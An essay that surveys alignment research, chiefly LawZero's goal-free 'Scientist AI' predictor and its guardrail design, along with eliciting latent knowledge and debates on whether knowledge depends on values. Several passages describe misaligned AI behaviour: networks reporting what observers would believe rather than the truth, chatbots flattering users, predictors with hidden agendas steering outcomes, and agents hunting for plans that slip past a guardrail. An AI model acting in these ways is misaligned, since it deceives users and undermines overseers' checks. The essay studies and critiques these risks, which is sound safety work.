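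A network trained to answer questions about what it knows may instead learn to predict what people would believe. Suppose a network predicts the footage from a camera over the town square, and engineers train it to answer "Is the town dry?" on thousands of nights when they know the truth. It could get every answer right either by reporting what its own model implies about the town or by predicting what an engineer would conclude from the footage. The two methods give different answers when someone has tampered with the camera or water is rising out of view, which is when the engineers most need an honest answer. Researchers call the problem of getting the network to use the first method rather than the second "eliciting latent knowledge". More examples will help only if they include cases where the footage would mislead an engineer and the engineers have found out the truth some other way.

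This is a problem of honesty as well as knowledge. The network may have an excellent model of the flood and still give the answer that people would have given without that model.

### Whether learners arrive at the same concepts

A hopeful reply to these problems starts from De Blanc's expectation that an old and a new model will resemble each other because both model the same reality. The same should be true of a person's model and a machine's. If dividing the world into sheep, rivers and diamonds makes it easier to predict, a capable learner should discover these categories without being taught them. People's categories of value may also help a machine that has to predict people, since nobody could forecast how a town will react to a flood without some idea of what its people consider fair. If so, the concepts that designers need will already be somewhere in the machine, and more capable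 machines will have better versions of them. LessWrong's page likewise says that value learning, unusually for an alignment technique, should work better as machines become more capable.

Recent work on assistance games only partly supports this reply. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, the assistant once built the walls of a house too tall. After the player removed one block, the assistant removed the others at the same height. The goal was only a grid of blocks, with no concept of a wall, so the assistant had apparently learned to treat a wall's height as one thing, much as a person would. But it had trained on a collection of houses, so the agreement is less surprising than it would be in a machine that had learned about buildings some other way. The player and the assistant also shared the same ten types of block from the start, just as the human and the robot in *Corrigible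 Assistance in One Round* share a short list of possible Tetris shapes. Such work shows that a machine can learn someone's goal when the two share a vocabulary, but it doesn't test whether they would arrive at the same vocabulary independently.

A machine's concepts may need to be more than similar to ours once it starts to optimise. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, recalls that the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails. A tail had been good evidence of a dead rat, but the catchers began to cut off the tails and release the rats to breed. Likewise, a machine whose concept of health matched a farmer's in every ordinary case could find an unusual case where the two differ, if it could score highest there. How much this matters depends on how hard the machine searches, since a vet whose concept of health differs slightly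 from the farmer's can still do the sheep a lot of good.

### Assumptions that nobody can justify

Worley believes that every scheme for aligning a machine faces a deeper problem, which philosophers call epistemic circularity. To know anything reliably, we need a reliable way to tell truth from error, but to know that the method is reliable, we must already know something else. Ancient Greek sceptics raised this problem, and Worley thinks it probably has no complete solution. People get by because they take a few things for granted and reason from there. A machine's designers have to do the same when they choose its prior, decide what counts as evidence of a preference, or assume that old and new concepts correspond.

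Since nobody can show that these assumptions are true, Worley proposes choosing them by what would happen if they were false. Rejecting a scheme that would have worked is bad, but trusting one that fails is much worse, so he prefers the assumptions that make the second mistake less likely. For example, suppose designers build a machine to look for moral facts, but there aren't any. The machine might settle on the Golden Rule. Alice wants cake and wants nobody else to have any, and Bob feels the same about pie. The machine could easily give each of them what they like, but it may reason that Alice cannot really want cake, since she wouldn't want others to eat it. Worley therefore recommends that machines remain undecided about whether moral facts exist. Such a machine could still take account of moral facts if it found them.

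The proposal is sensible but still circular, because judging which assumption would do less harm if false requires predicting how machines would behave under each, and those predictions rest on further assumptions. In his second example, Worley first finds it safer to assume that machines will have no minds, because methods that work on a machine's code and behaviour don't need it to have one. He then reverses his answer because he believes these methods will almost certainly fail, for the same reason the bounty on rats' tails did. Someone less pessimistic about the methods would keep the first answer.

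Circularity is not a problem specific to AI. Engineers can't justify their trust in induction either, yet they can build bridges that usually stay up. But no proof of safety can do without assumptions, and Neth describes a tradeoff in choosing them. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, allow interesting proofs about machines that may never exist, while weaker ones apply to many more machines but allow us to prove little about them. Designers can still prefer assumptions they can check. Carey would like the shutdown mechanism to be a small piece of code that engineers could verify line by line, and that would work even if the robot's prior, reward function and categories were all wrong.

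## AI designed to predict without having goals

Every robot in the off-switch game has the goal of serving a person, and problems arise when it is wrong about how to do that. A designer might avoid these problems by building a machine with no goals. The town could unplug its floodgate controller, keep the forecasting program, and let the council decide how to respond to a 30% chance of a surge. If a machine can have excellent knowledge without having goals, safety work could start with how the machine forms its beliefs, as the knowledge-first view holds, and leave values to people.

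Researchers have long discussed such machines as oracles. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined them in a 2012 paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*. In much of this early work, researchers assumed that a superintelligence already existed and asked how to contain it while still getting answers from it. But containing a system does not remove its goals, and an oracle with goals could choose its answers for their effects on its readers.

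The strongest current proposal is Scientist AI, which would be trained so that it never acquires goals. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says his research long took human intelligence as its model, including the capacity to pursue goals. He now doubts that it is wise to keep imitating people, along with their biases and ability to deceive.

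LawZero's researchers have developed the idea in three main papers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argued that understanding the world is safer than acting in it, and set out a research plan. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, used the distinction between describing what is and prescribing what ought to be as a design principle. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the third paper, a mathematical argument for safety, on 2 July.

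The design principle relies on Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The laws of physics predict where an apple will fall "no matter the moral character of the person sleeping underneath", as Fornasiere and colleagues put it. If no collection of facts implies a preference, a machine could in principle learn all the facts and prefer nothing. But Hume's point is about logical implication. Training that teaches a machine facts might still give it preferences in some other way, so most of LawZero's work is about the training.

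### Goals that nobody specified

LawZero calls the danger implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never asked for and may not be able to detect. One source is imitation. People write to persuade, sell and excuse themselves, so a network that predicts a swindler's next sentence has to model his goal. If developers then let the network write the sentence, that sentence serves the swindler's goal. Another source is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the effect its replies have on the people who rate them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives this as the reason chatbots flatter their users.

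Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome has almost none, however intelligent she is. Goal-directedness is a tendency to favour some outcomes over others when the evidence gives no reason to. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to assign high probability to the correct labels doesn't have it, but it would if its developers arbitrarily counted mistakes about cats twice. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it.

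"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" claims that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to pose the dangers it describes, so a designer can keep the intelligence and remove the other two. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, and its only action is to report a probability. This limit on its actions is weaker than it looks, because a reported 0.9 probability that a dam will fail could still lead a town to evacuate if residents trust it. The system's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the absence of goals.

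### Attributing claims to their sources

Before a Scientist AI is trained, a process called contextualisation would sort every record in its training data into two kinds. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would go in as facts. Everything else would go in as a report that a certain person said a certain thing at a certain time. For example, "the Sun revolves around the Earth" would go in as a report that Ptolemy wrote it, which is true even though the claim is false.

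Suppose the farmer writes to the council that people are sleeping in his barn. The record says only that he wrote this. Whether anyone is there becomes a latent variable, which the machine has to infer. Say it starts with a probability of 0.1 that the barn is occupied. The farmer would write the letter with probability 0.9 if it were, and 0.2 if it weren't, since he would like the gate kept shut in any case. The probability that people are there is then

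(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

If ten neighbours copy his letter without looking in the barn, the figure stays at a third, because the copies are evidence only about the neighbours. But a language model trained on all eleven letters would become more likely to write that the barn is full. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat.

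*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the safety argument and the full account of the method. Whenever someone asserts a claim, the machine must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for the assertion. Otherwise, it might learn only who tends to say what. This rule lets the machine explain a newspaper report, forty insurance claims and a gap in the parish records by a single hidden fact, such as a flood last March. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the machine to settle on facts as explanations, but they call this a premise that needs testing.

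Contextualisation is the most purely epistemological part of the design, and it is unfinished. The safety argument lists requirements for it but gives no complete algorithm. Someone must decide which records to treat as facts, and a faulty source, such as a river gauge stuck at "low", will supply false ones. The method also helps little with moral questions. The data records "Torture is wrong" as something people have said, and Bengio and colleagues state that their machine, like a human scientist, has no guarantee of reaching the moral truth.

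### Training without news of the consequences

Suppose the engineers test several versions of their flood forecaster and keep the one whose forecasts lead to the fewest floods. They might end up with a version that always gives a 0.9 chance of flooding, because the council would then always open the gate. The engineers would have selected the program for its effect on the council, and its forecasts would be inaccurate.

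Scientist AI is trained under a requirement called consequence invariance, which forbids rewarding, penalising or selecting a version of the machine during training because of what its answers bring about. Engineers may score it only on how close it comes to the right probabilities given a fixed set of records. They may not choose the version that proves most accurate after release, since a forecaster can become accurate by making its forecasts come true. They can add what happened after release to the records for a later machine. But the requirement covers only one training run at a time, so a company that dropped every design whose forecasts had annoyed its customers would be selecting by consequences between runs.

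The machine is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from a given prior and data. As in Solomonoff's method, simpler theories start with more weight, and nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that this prior also discourages hypotheses with hidden agendas. A theory that uses extra bits to describe a schemer who contributes nothing to the predictions starts out far less probable.

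The safety argument gives consequence invariance a formal test. Take any relabelling σ of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities as they were, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A training objective J passes if

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every predictor Q and every such σ. An objective that gave extra marks when coins landed heads would fail, because the swap would change the marks.

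Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a marker that moves left or right along a line at random. Published forecasts can change the odds of each step. A predictor that satisfies the same symmetry can't push the marker towards +5 from every position, because in the mirror image it would have to push towards −5 just as hard. It could still push the marker towards 0, which stays in the same place when the line is mirrored. How much protection the condition gives thus depends on how many symmetries the situation has. A flooded town and a dry one are not mirror images, so it is much less clear what the condition excludes there. The team leaves the exact relation between the formal test and the plain requirement for later work.

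### A free generator and a neutral estimator

The estimator assigns probabilities but doesn't produce hypotheses, so Scientist AI has a second component, a generator, that proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning for the estimator to evaluate. If a user asks whether the floodgate will jam tonight, the generator might propose that the hinge has rusted. If the estimator puts the probability of rust at 0.2, and the probability of a jam at 0.9 with rust and 0.1 without it, the overall probability of a jam is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26.

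Fornasiere and colleagues say that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator can assess them impartially. They compare this to proof systems in which a weak but honest checker benefits from a powerful, untrusted prover. The arrangement also looks much like Popper's conjecture and criticism. It partly answers Deutsch's complaint that Bayesian updating cannot produce new guesses, because here the generator produces them.

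The comparison with proofs slightly overstates what the estimator can do. A checker can verify every step of a proof, but an estimator can only estimate how likely a hypothesis is, and may be wrong. A biased generator could also mislead by omission. If its arguments leave out the hinge, the estimator can reject every bad argument it receives and still have to rely on its own unaided estimate about the gate.

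### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup could predict that Brazil will lose and then make the forecast accurate by playing badly. LawZero uses this example to introduce what machine learning researchers call performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the event it is about. This is a problem even for a forecaster who does not care about the result.

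Suppose a machine publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If the figure is 0.2 or less, savers stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. Any higher figure starts a run, and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Either 0.05 or 0.99 would therefore be correct if the machine published it. A machine trained with rewards for real-world accuracy would publish 0.99 and start the run, because the outcome would then be more certain and its forecast would score better.

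In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the machine what would happen if its answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it at once. Armstrong and a colleague had suggested something similar for oracles in 2017. For the bank, the answer is 0.05. But such answers can be useless to anyone who reads them. If the probability of a motorway jam is 0.9 when nobody sees a forecast, but 0.1 when drivers read a warning and stay at home, a published figure of 0.9 will be badly wrong.

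The 2026 papers use a larger family of counterfactual questions. For each possible answer *q*, the trainers ask how probable the event would be if the machine were to output *q*. A separate program, called the scaffold, then looks for an answer that remains true once people have heard it:

q = Q(y | x, do(output = q))

Here *y* is the event and *x* the background information. The "do" means that someone sets the output by hand, so it is not evidence of anything. If savers learn that a well-informed forecaster chose to publish 0.99, they may infer that it had bad information about the bank. A 0.99 typed in by an engineer is unrelated to the bank's accounts, but it can still frighten savers. The machine learns to predict this fright without ever being rewarded for causing or preventing it.

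In the motorway example, the equation has no solution if drivers stay at home whenever the figure is 0.5 or more, so the scaffold can only release the figure with the smallest error, which is 0.4. The bank example has two solutions, and somebody must choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that LawZero's design moves this choice from the predictor to the scaffold. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest taking the answer that commits least about the future, which here is 0.05. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to take the safer answer, which means that its designers must have specified that bank failures are bad.

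This approach works only if the machine answers the counterfactual questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. There are few records of what happens when a trusted forecaster predicts that a healthy bank will collapse. One proposal in the safety argument is to stage small cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and add the results to the training data. Nobody knows whether a machine could learn about bank runs from such small cases.

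### What the safety argument assumes and concludes

The safety argument is about hidden goals in the predictor. It doesn't cover people who misuse honest predictions, isolated mistakes due to poor data, or several predictors interacting. To define danger, a designer picks a harmful event. A guardrail removes the answers it flags as risky, and the predictor counts as dangerous if releasing the rest would raise the odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with releasing no answers.

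Next, sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from the ideal probabilities. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply the share within a band. The theorem is

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous (R) and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common (C), the risk is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines if we assume C is finite. The hard part is showing that C and R are small.

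Bengio and colleagues think R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

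A sceptic would deny that the errors are independent. Suppose one predictor in a hundred has picked up the mistaken idea that people who joke about their despair are never at risk. That single idea could produce all 10,000 errors, in which case one predictor in a hundred would make them all. The team answers that a systematic misunderstanding would also conflict with other evidence, which training penalises. This is plausible for a crude mistake but less so for a subtle one.

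They think C is small because nothing in training favours harm. Dangerous predictors could become more common only through an accidental link with something training does favour. This is a good reason to expect less scheming than in a system rewarded for results, but neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Researchers could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove it.

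The argument also depends on the ideal predictor being safe behind its guardrail, but small risks can compound. If each of 100 answers multiplies the odds of a disaster by 1.05, together they multiply the odds by about 130, even though no single answer looks alarming. That turns a risk of one in 10,000 into roughly one in 80.

The case for Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, though they propose some, such as checking whether the machine distinguishes "the bridge is safe" from "the mayor said that the bridge is safe" across paraphrases and translations. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on the system is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In 2025 the team noted that researchers had tried its preferred methods for sampling theories only on short theories in specialised fields.

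### Deciding what counts as harm

LawZero wants to use the predictor as a guardrail that checks risky answers and the actions of other AI systems. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates the chance at 55 per cent. Before releasing this figure, the system estimates that doing so has a 30 per cent chance of causing an event its designers have marked as harmful. That is far too high, so the system replies "noprediction".

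Hardly anyone would object to that verdict, but the floodgate case is harder. Suppose an AI agent operates the gate and needs the guardrail's approval before it acts. The river is rising, the agent proposes to open the gate, and the guardrail has to estimate whether this "will cause harm". Its forecasts, which are perfect, are as follows.

| What counts as harm | Probability if the gate opens | Probability if it stays shut |
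|---|---|---|
| Somebody's property floods | 1 | 0.3 |
| The town floods | 0 | 0.3 |
| Somebody dies | 0.02 | 0.15 |

If the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 0.05 chance of harm, it forbids opening the gate on the first definition and permits it on the other two. If the limit is 0.01, it also forbids opening on the third, although opening is much the less deadly choice. No improvement in the forecasts would settle which definition or which limit is right. (Some philosophers think that a similar judgement enters whenever a scientist accepts a hypothesis.)

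The 2026 version avoids one of these results by comparing each action with doing nothing. Opening the gate lowers the chance of a death from 0.15 to 0.02, so it passes. But someone must define doing nothing. If the gate normally stands open, shutting it is the action that needs approval, and on the first definition it passes easily because it lowers the chance of flooded property from 1 to 0.3. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they say that cases where it is risky need separate analysis. Floodgates and hospitals are among those cases.

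Designers also choose which questions to ask the guardrail. None of the three definitions would show that the town had spared itself by harming the same farmer five years in a row. If nobody asks the guardrail about fairness, its predictions will not cover fairness, no matter how well it could have predicted the farmer's complaints.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested handling vague rules by having the machine work out the plausible interpretations of a rule such as "do no harm" and block an action that was too likely to break any of them. This is sensible protection against loopholes. On the night of the flood, though, opening the gate breaks the rule under one interpretation and leaving it shut breaks the rule under all three. Even if the machine knows exactly how people use the word "harm", the council would still have to decide which meaning should apply to the gate.

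Bengio and colleagues call the definition of harm a normative decision that people should make, and say that a definition able to withstand determined optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They add that their own definition need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. A bad definition gives the predictor no motive to deceive anyone. This is an advantage over writing a goal into an agent, but the separation between values and prediction isn't quite complete. They also require training to give enough weight to questions about the chosen harm, so the designers' values influence which questions the machine learns to answer well, though not which answers it gives.

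LawZero's design still depends on values, but it needs fewer of them and makes them visible. A guardrail needs only a list of things to prevent, not a complete ranking of outcomes, and a council could read and amend that list. The predictor does not choose what goes on it. LawZero says the predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle but has no motive to follow the principle. Training of this kind produces a system that neither flatters nor schemes, but it does not make the system morally good.

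### From predictor to agent

A few lines of code could turn a predictor into an agent. The code could get the chance of a flood from the predictor, weigh the losses and carry out the better act, which would recreate the original floodgate controller. The controller's beliefs would come from the predictor and its values from whoever wrote the code.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described this danger, in which a user keeps asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers and feeds back the results. Fornasiere and colleagues would forbid the public to ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. That would block this route but not the floodgate code, which queries the predictor only about what would follow from each act, the sort of question a predictor is built to answer. LawZero therefore also relies on filters, restricted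 access and the law.

Bengio and colleagues expect people to build agents on top of the predictor, and in some cases want them to. One worry is that a system that can't run experiments or use tools will lose out to those that can. The team replies that the scaffold, the software built around the predictor, can do both under explicit rules that people can audit, while the predictor stays neutral. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor first estimates the likely benefits and harms, and other, partly independent controls add further checks.

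A goal written in readable code is easier to inspect than one encoded in a network's weights, but it may be no better as a goal. Anyone could read the instruction given to Soares's machine, to produce signs of human happiness, and the machine would still fill the world with mechanical figures. An agent that searches hard for plans the guardrail will approve also puts the definition of harm under the kind of pressure that Bengio and colleagues say it need not withstand. Their theorem does not cover the safety of such agents. In 2025 they said that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and that strong guarantees would probably also require limits on how people build the agent.

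### Whether it would work in practice, and in time

Even if the theory is right, a real machine could fall short of it, because exact Bayesian inference is infeasible and the data are finite. Bengio and colleagues reply that errors shrink with more computing power, that designers can leave a margin for those that remain, and that the machine can abstain when it is unsure. They add that being inaccurate doesn't give a machine a reason to steer the world. This last point is fair, and it separates incompetence from scheming more clearly than most discussions do. But their guarantee against overconfidence holds for most questions and allows rare exceptions, which a hostile user or an agent trying to get past the guardrail would look for.

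The predictor might also contain information that it doesn't report, like the network that detects the coming flood but answers as an engineer watching the footage would. The team replies that the machine has to express its reasons as statements and estimate their probabilities too, so a false conclusion would tend to conflict with them. They concede that this check might miss beliefs the network cannot put into words.

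The other practical objection is that Scientist AI may arrive too late, because companies are already building powerful agents. The full version can't start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. Developers would have to train it from scratch, using methods that nobody has shown to work at that scale. According to the safety argument, a Scientist AI could match the predictive power of ordinary language models with the same data and computing power, but this is an engineering requirement that the argument does not verify.

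Bengio's team anticipated the objection with a policy it calls "anytime preparedness". The researchers work on quick and slow solutions in parallel, so that they always have something to offer. The quick solution is to fine-tune an existing language model to estimate risks and explain its estimates, then use it as a guardrail until the real predictor is ready. This is a reasonable hedge, but if dangerous agents come soon, this stopgap will be the guardrail available. It would start as an imitator of people, with whatever implicit goals it had absorbed from them, and the safety theorem would not apply to it.

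## Whether knowledge depends on values

LawZero's plan for a predictor without goals assumes that a machine can find out how things are while people decide what matters. Some philosophers doubt that these two tasks are separable. If knowing involves valuing, a theory of value comes first even for a machine that only answers questions, and designers who start from knowledge have made value judgements without noticing. The claim that knowing involves valuing can mean that a scientist has to consider how bad a mistake would be before accepting a hypothesis. It can also mean that truth is itself a value, or that nothing can understand the world unless something in the world matters to it.

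### How much evidence is enough

As Heather Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers once tried to hold science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. They accepted that values might affect how scientists arrive at an idea, but denied that values should affect how scientists justify it. Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values affect justification too. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable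 chain reaction.

Suppose a regulator must declare a new drug either safe or unsafe. Calling a dangerous drug safe costs 50 times as much as calling a safe drug unsafe, and a correct verdict costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the drug is safe, the expected costs are

declare it safe: 50 × (1 − p)
declare it unsafe: 1 × p

Declaring the drug safe is better when 50(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, or when *p* is greater than 50/51, about 0.98. If the trials put *p* at 0.97, the expected loss is 1.5 for "safe" and 0.97 for "unsafe", so the regulator should reject the drug. Someone who thinks the ratio should be 20 rather than 50 has a threshold of 20/21, about 0.952, and should approve it. The two can agree about every trial result and still disagree about how to weigh the patients whom the drug might poison against those who will go without treatment.

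Rudner thought that scientists who ignore the value judgements in their work still make them, but haphazardly. He wanted scientists to state these judgements and even to work out which ones they ought to make. He concluded that science needs "a science of ethics" to become more objective, which is very close to saying that a theory of value comes first.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. His *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) considers the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, and a mistaken "safe" is 50 times as bad as a mistaken "unsafe" for the child but only 5 times as bad for the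 monkey. Then the doctor should use the vaccine only if the probability is above 0.98, and the vet only if it is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Accepting the hypothesis would mislead the doctor and rejecting it would mislead the vet, but a scientist who reports the probability of 0.9 lets both decide correctly.

The difficulty is worse for a law of physics, which bears on many decisions with different stakes, so no single threshold for accepting it could suit them all. Jeffrey therefore thought a scientist's proper job is to supply probabilities. LawZero's estimator takes much the same approach.

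Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that determining that the probability is 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.9, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses, including those about probabilities, is not a scientist's job. He still considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

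Jeffrey seems to be right about the principle. Being 90 per cent confident that a vaccine is safe is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence, just as being tired is different from believing that one is tired. A machine could have the confidence without accepting the claim, so Rudner's regress need not start.

In practice, the probability is harder to settle. Suppose that twelve patients dropped out of the drug trial and nobody knows why. If the drug made them ill, the probability that it is safe is 0.96. If they moved away, it is 0.99. The threshold of 0.98 lies between them. The statistician could assign a probability to each explanation, but those probabilities would rest on further assumptions, and eventually she must stop checking and report a figure. How long she should keep checking depends partly on how bad an error would be. In *The scientist qua policy advisor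 makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, arguing that, for deep-seated practical reasons, they can't avoid value judgements.

Some claims also contain values in their wording. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, borrows the term "mixed claims" for empirical claims about things defined partly by a value judgement, such as "This training method makes language models more helpful". Someone who thinks that long, nuanced answers help people more than users' ratings suggest may conclude that the method works less well than its inventors believe. Reporting a probability doesn't remove the value judgement, because the probability that a model is harmless depends on what counts as harm. Researchers could state their definition, as in "if harmless means this, the probability is 0.9", but Dung finds that none of the abstracts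 of the empirical studies used as examples in the paper labels its assumptions as ethical.

So designers can't expect a machine's reports to be free of their own judgements about what is worth checking and what the words mean. But the truth still doesn't depend on values. The drug does not become more poisonous because more people will take it, and the regulator can't apply the threshold of 0.98 until someone has estimated *p*. Rudner's argument shows that acting on knowledge, and usually stating it, requires values as well as evidence, but it doesn't show that values come first.

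### Truth as a value

The German philosopher Heinrich Rickert (1863–1936) thought that knowing is more than having a picture of the world. A camera in the town square records the same dry cobbles whether or not anyone concludes that the town is dry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heinrich Rickert* (2013), he pointed out that the judgement "this paper is white" has the same content as the question "is this paper white?" The judgement adds a yes, which means taking a stand on the content, so he called judging an "act of valuing". He concluded that the standard for a true judgement is the value of truth, which holds whether or not anyone recognises it.

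Rickert saw a gap in this argument. People feel compelled to say yes to "2 + 2 = 4", but that feeling doesn't prove there is a value behind it. He therefore added a second argument that starts from propositions, which can be true or false without anyone judging them. Even so, a standard of correctness need not be something that anyone values. A chess move can be a blunder even if neither player cares who wins, because the rules fix what counts as winning. Similarly, a judgement that doesn't fit the facts may be wrong simply because the purpose of a judgement is to fit the facts.

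Even if Rickert was right, the value-first view can't easily rely on him. He thought all philosophy had to start from and rest on epistemology, and he reached his theory of value through it. His system also treats truth and morality as separate values, with truth belonging to logic and morality to ethics. Rickert later embraced National Socialism. A lifetime of work on the value of truth evidently didn't protect him from terrible moral judgement, though this doesn't refute his theory of truth.

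### Machines that miss the point of an inquiry

Scientists also want theories to be simple, consistent and wide in scope. Solomonoff's learner has a preference for simplicity built into its starting weights before it observes anything. Florian Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* treats such qualities as instrumental, meaning they are good for science only when they help it reach truth, knowledge or understanding. Each of those three can be worth having for its own sake, and which takes priority depends on the type of research. Boge argues that designers face an epistemic version of the alignment problem, since the objective they give a machine may not match what the research is for.

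Designers sometimes knowingly train a system to produce one kind of knowledge and not another. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its training objective mostly measures how far the predicted atoms are from their real positions, and nothing in it rewards an account of how or why the protein folds. Biologists learned a great deal about protein shapes from the program, but it did not give them an understanding of folding.

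They may eventually get more. Researchers gave AlphaFold2 decoy structures and single sequences, without the evolutionary comparisons it normally relies on. Its confidence closely tracked how near each decoy was to the real shape, which suggests that it had learned something about the energies involved in folding. Boge does not find this kind of misalignment very worrying.

He worries more about a case in particle physics. Physicists looking for unknown particles trained a network called an autoencoder to compress and rebuild images of ordinary particle jets. They took a failure to rebuild an image as a sign that it might contain something new. Early results were promising, but when another team swapped the two sets of images, training the network on the supposedly anomalous ones and testing it on the ordinary ones, it could no longer detect anomalies. The images in the original anomalous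 set had simply been more complex. Once the network had learned to rebuild complex images, it could also rebuild simple ones, even if they were unfamiliar.

The team traced the fault to the training objective, which summed the squared errors in brightness. Missing one pixel of brightness 10 adds 100 to the error, while missing ten pixels of brightness 1 adds only 10. Training therefore favored getting the bright pixels right, whatever the faint ones might have shown. Nobody had intended this, and until someone swapped the images, the physicists could easily have believed they had a detector for new physics.

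This case resembles the parable of the tank photographs, except that the designers here wanted only knowledge. It supports a modest form of the value-first view, since even a system built only to seek knowledge needs a standard of success, and its designers can get that standard wrong just as they can get a moral goal wrong. But the physicists could find the mistake without a theory of the good life, as long as they knew what they were looking for and tested whether the network was finding it.

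Boge keeps this problem separate from moral alignment, and it is hard to see how good standards of inquiry could supply good moral standards. Inquiry encourages some habits that look moral, such as listening to critics and admitting mistakes, but a poisoner could also test her doses carefully, welcome corrections to her chemistry and give up a favourite theory when the evidence went against it.

### Whether understanding requires something at stake

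John Haugeland, a philosopher of mind, made a more radical claim in a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. He argued that a thought can be about something only if it can be right or wrong in a way that depends on the thing itself. Scientists achieve this by running experiments that can produce results their theories forbid. When that happens, they have to resolve the conflict, and sometimes they must face giving up the whole theory. Someone who didn't "give a damn" about such conflicts could not be a scientist. So on Haugeland's view, science depends on people who can commit themselves to something and take responsibility for it.

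He also described a practical difficulty that early AI had failed to solve. One example is translating "The box was in the pen" into a language that has different words for a playpen and a fountain pen. A person sees at once that size matters, since most boxes don't fit inside a fountain pen. A program with a thousand stored facts about boxes and pens has to find the few that are relevant, and there are about 166 million ways to choose just three facts from a thousand. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny, and the pen could plausibly be a fountain pen.

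The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke uses the term "relevance realisation" for the ability to find what matters in a situation. Some researchers who use the term trace this ability to being alive. An organism has to keep itself alive, so food and danger stand out to it. The idea resembles Bruiger's view that only things that maintain themselves are genuine agents.

Language models are strong evidence against the practical part of this argument. They routinely resolve ambiguities like the one about the pen, although they do not need food and nothing obvious threatens them. A defender could reply that they get their sense of relevance from training text written by people, who mention the size of a box when it matters to them. That may well be the right explanation, but it implies that a machine can use a sense of relevance without having the needs that produced it.

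Some readers of Haugeland think this misses the point. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his ideas to large language models and argues that care and the capacity for responsibility make understanding possible. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* describes his view that people can follow some stories only because they know what it is to feel guilt, shame or embarrassment. It isn't clear what would count as evidence against this. If a model correctly explains why a story is embarrassing, Haugeland's followers can say that it produced the right words without understanding them. They may be right, but then "understanding" no longer means an ability a designer could test.

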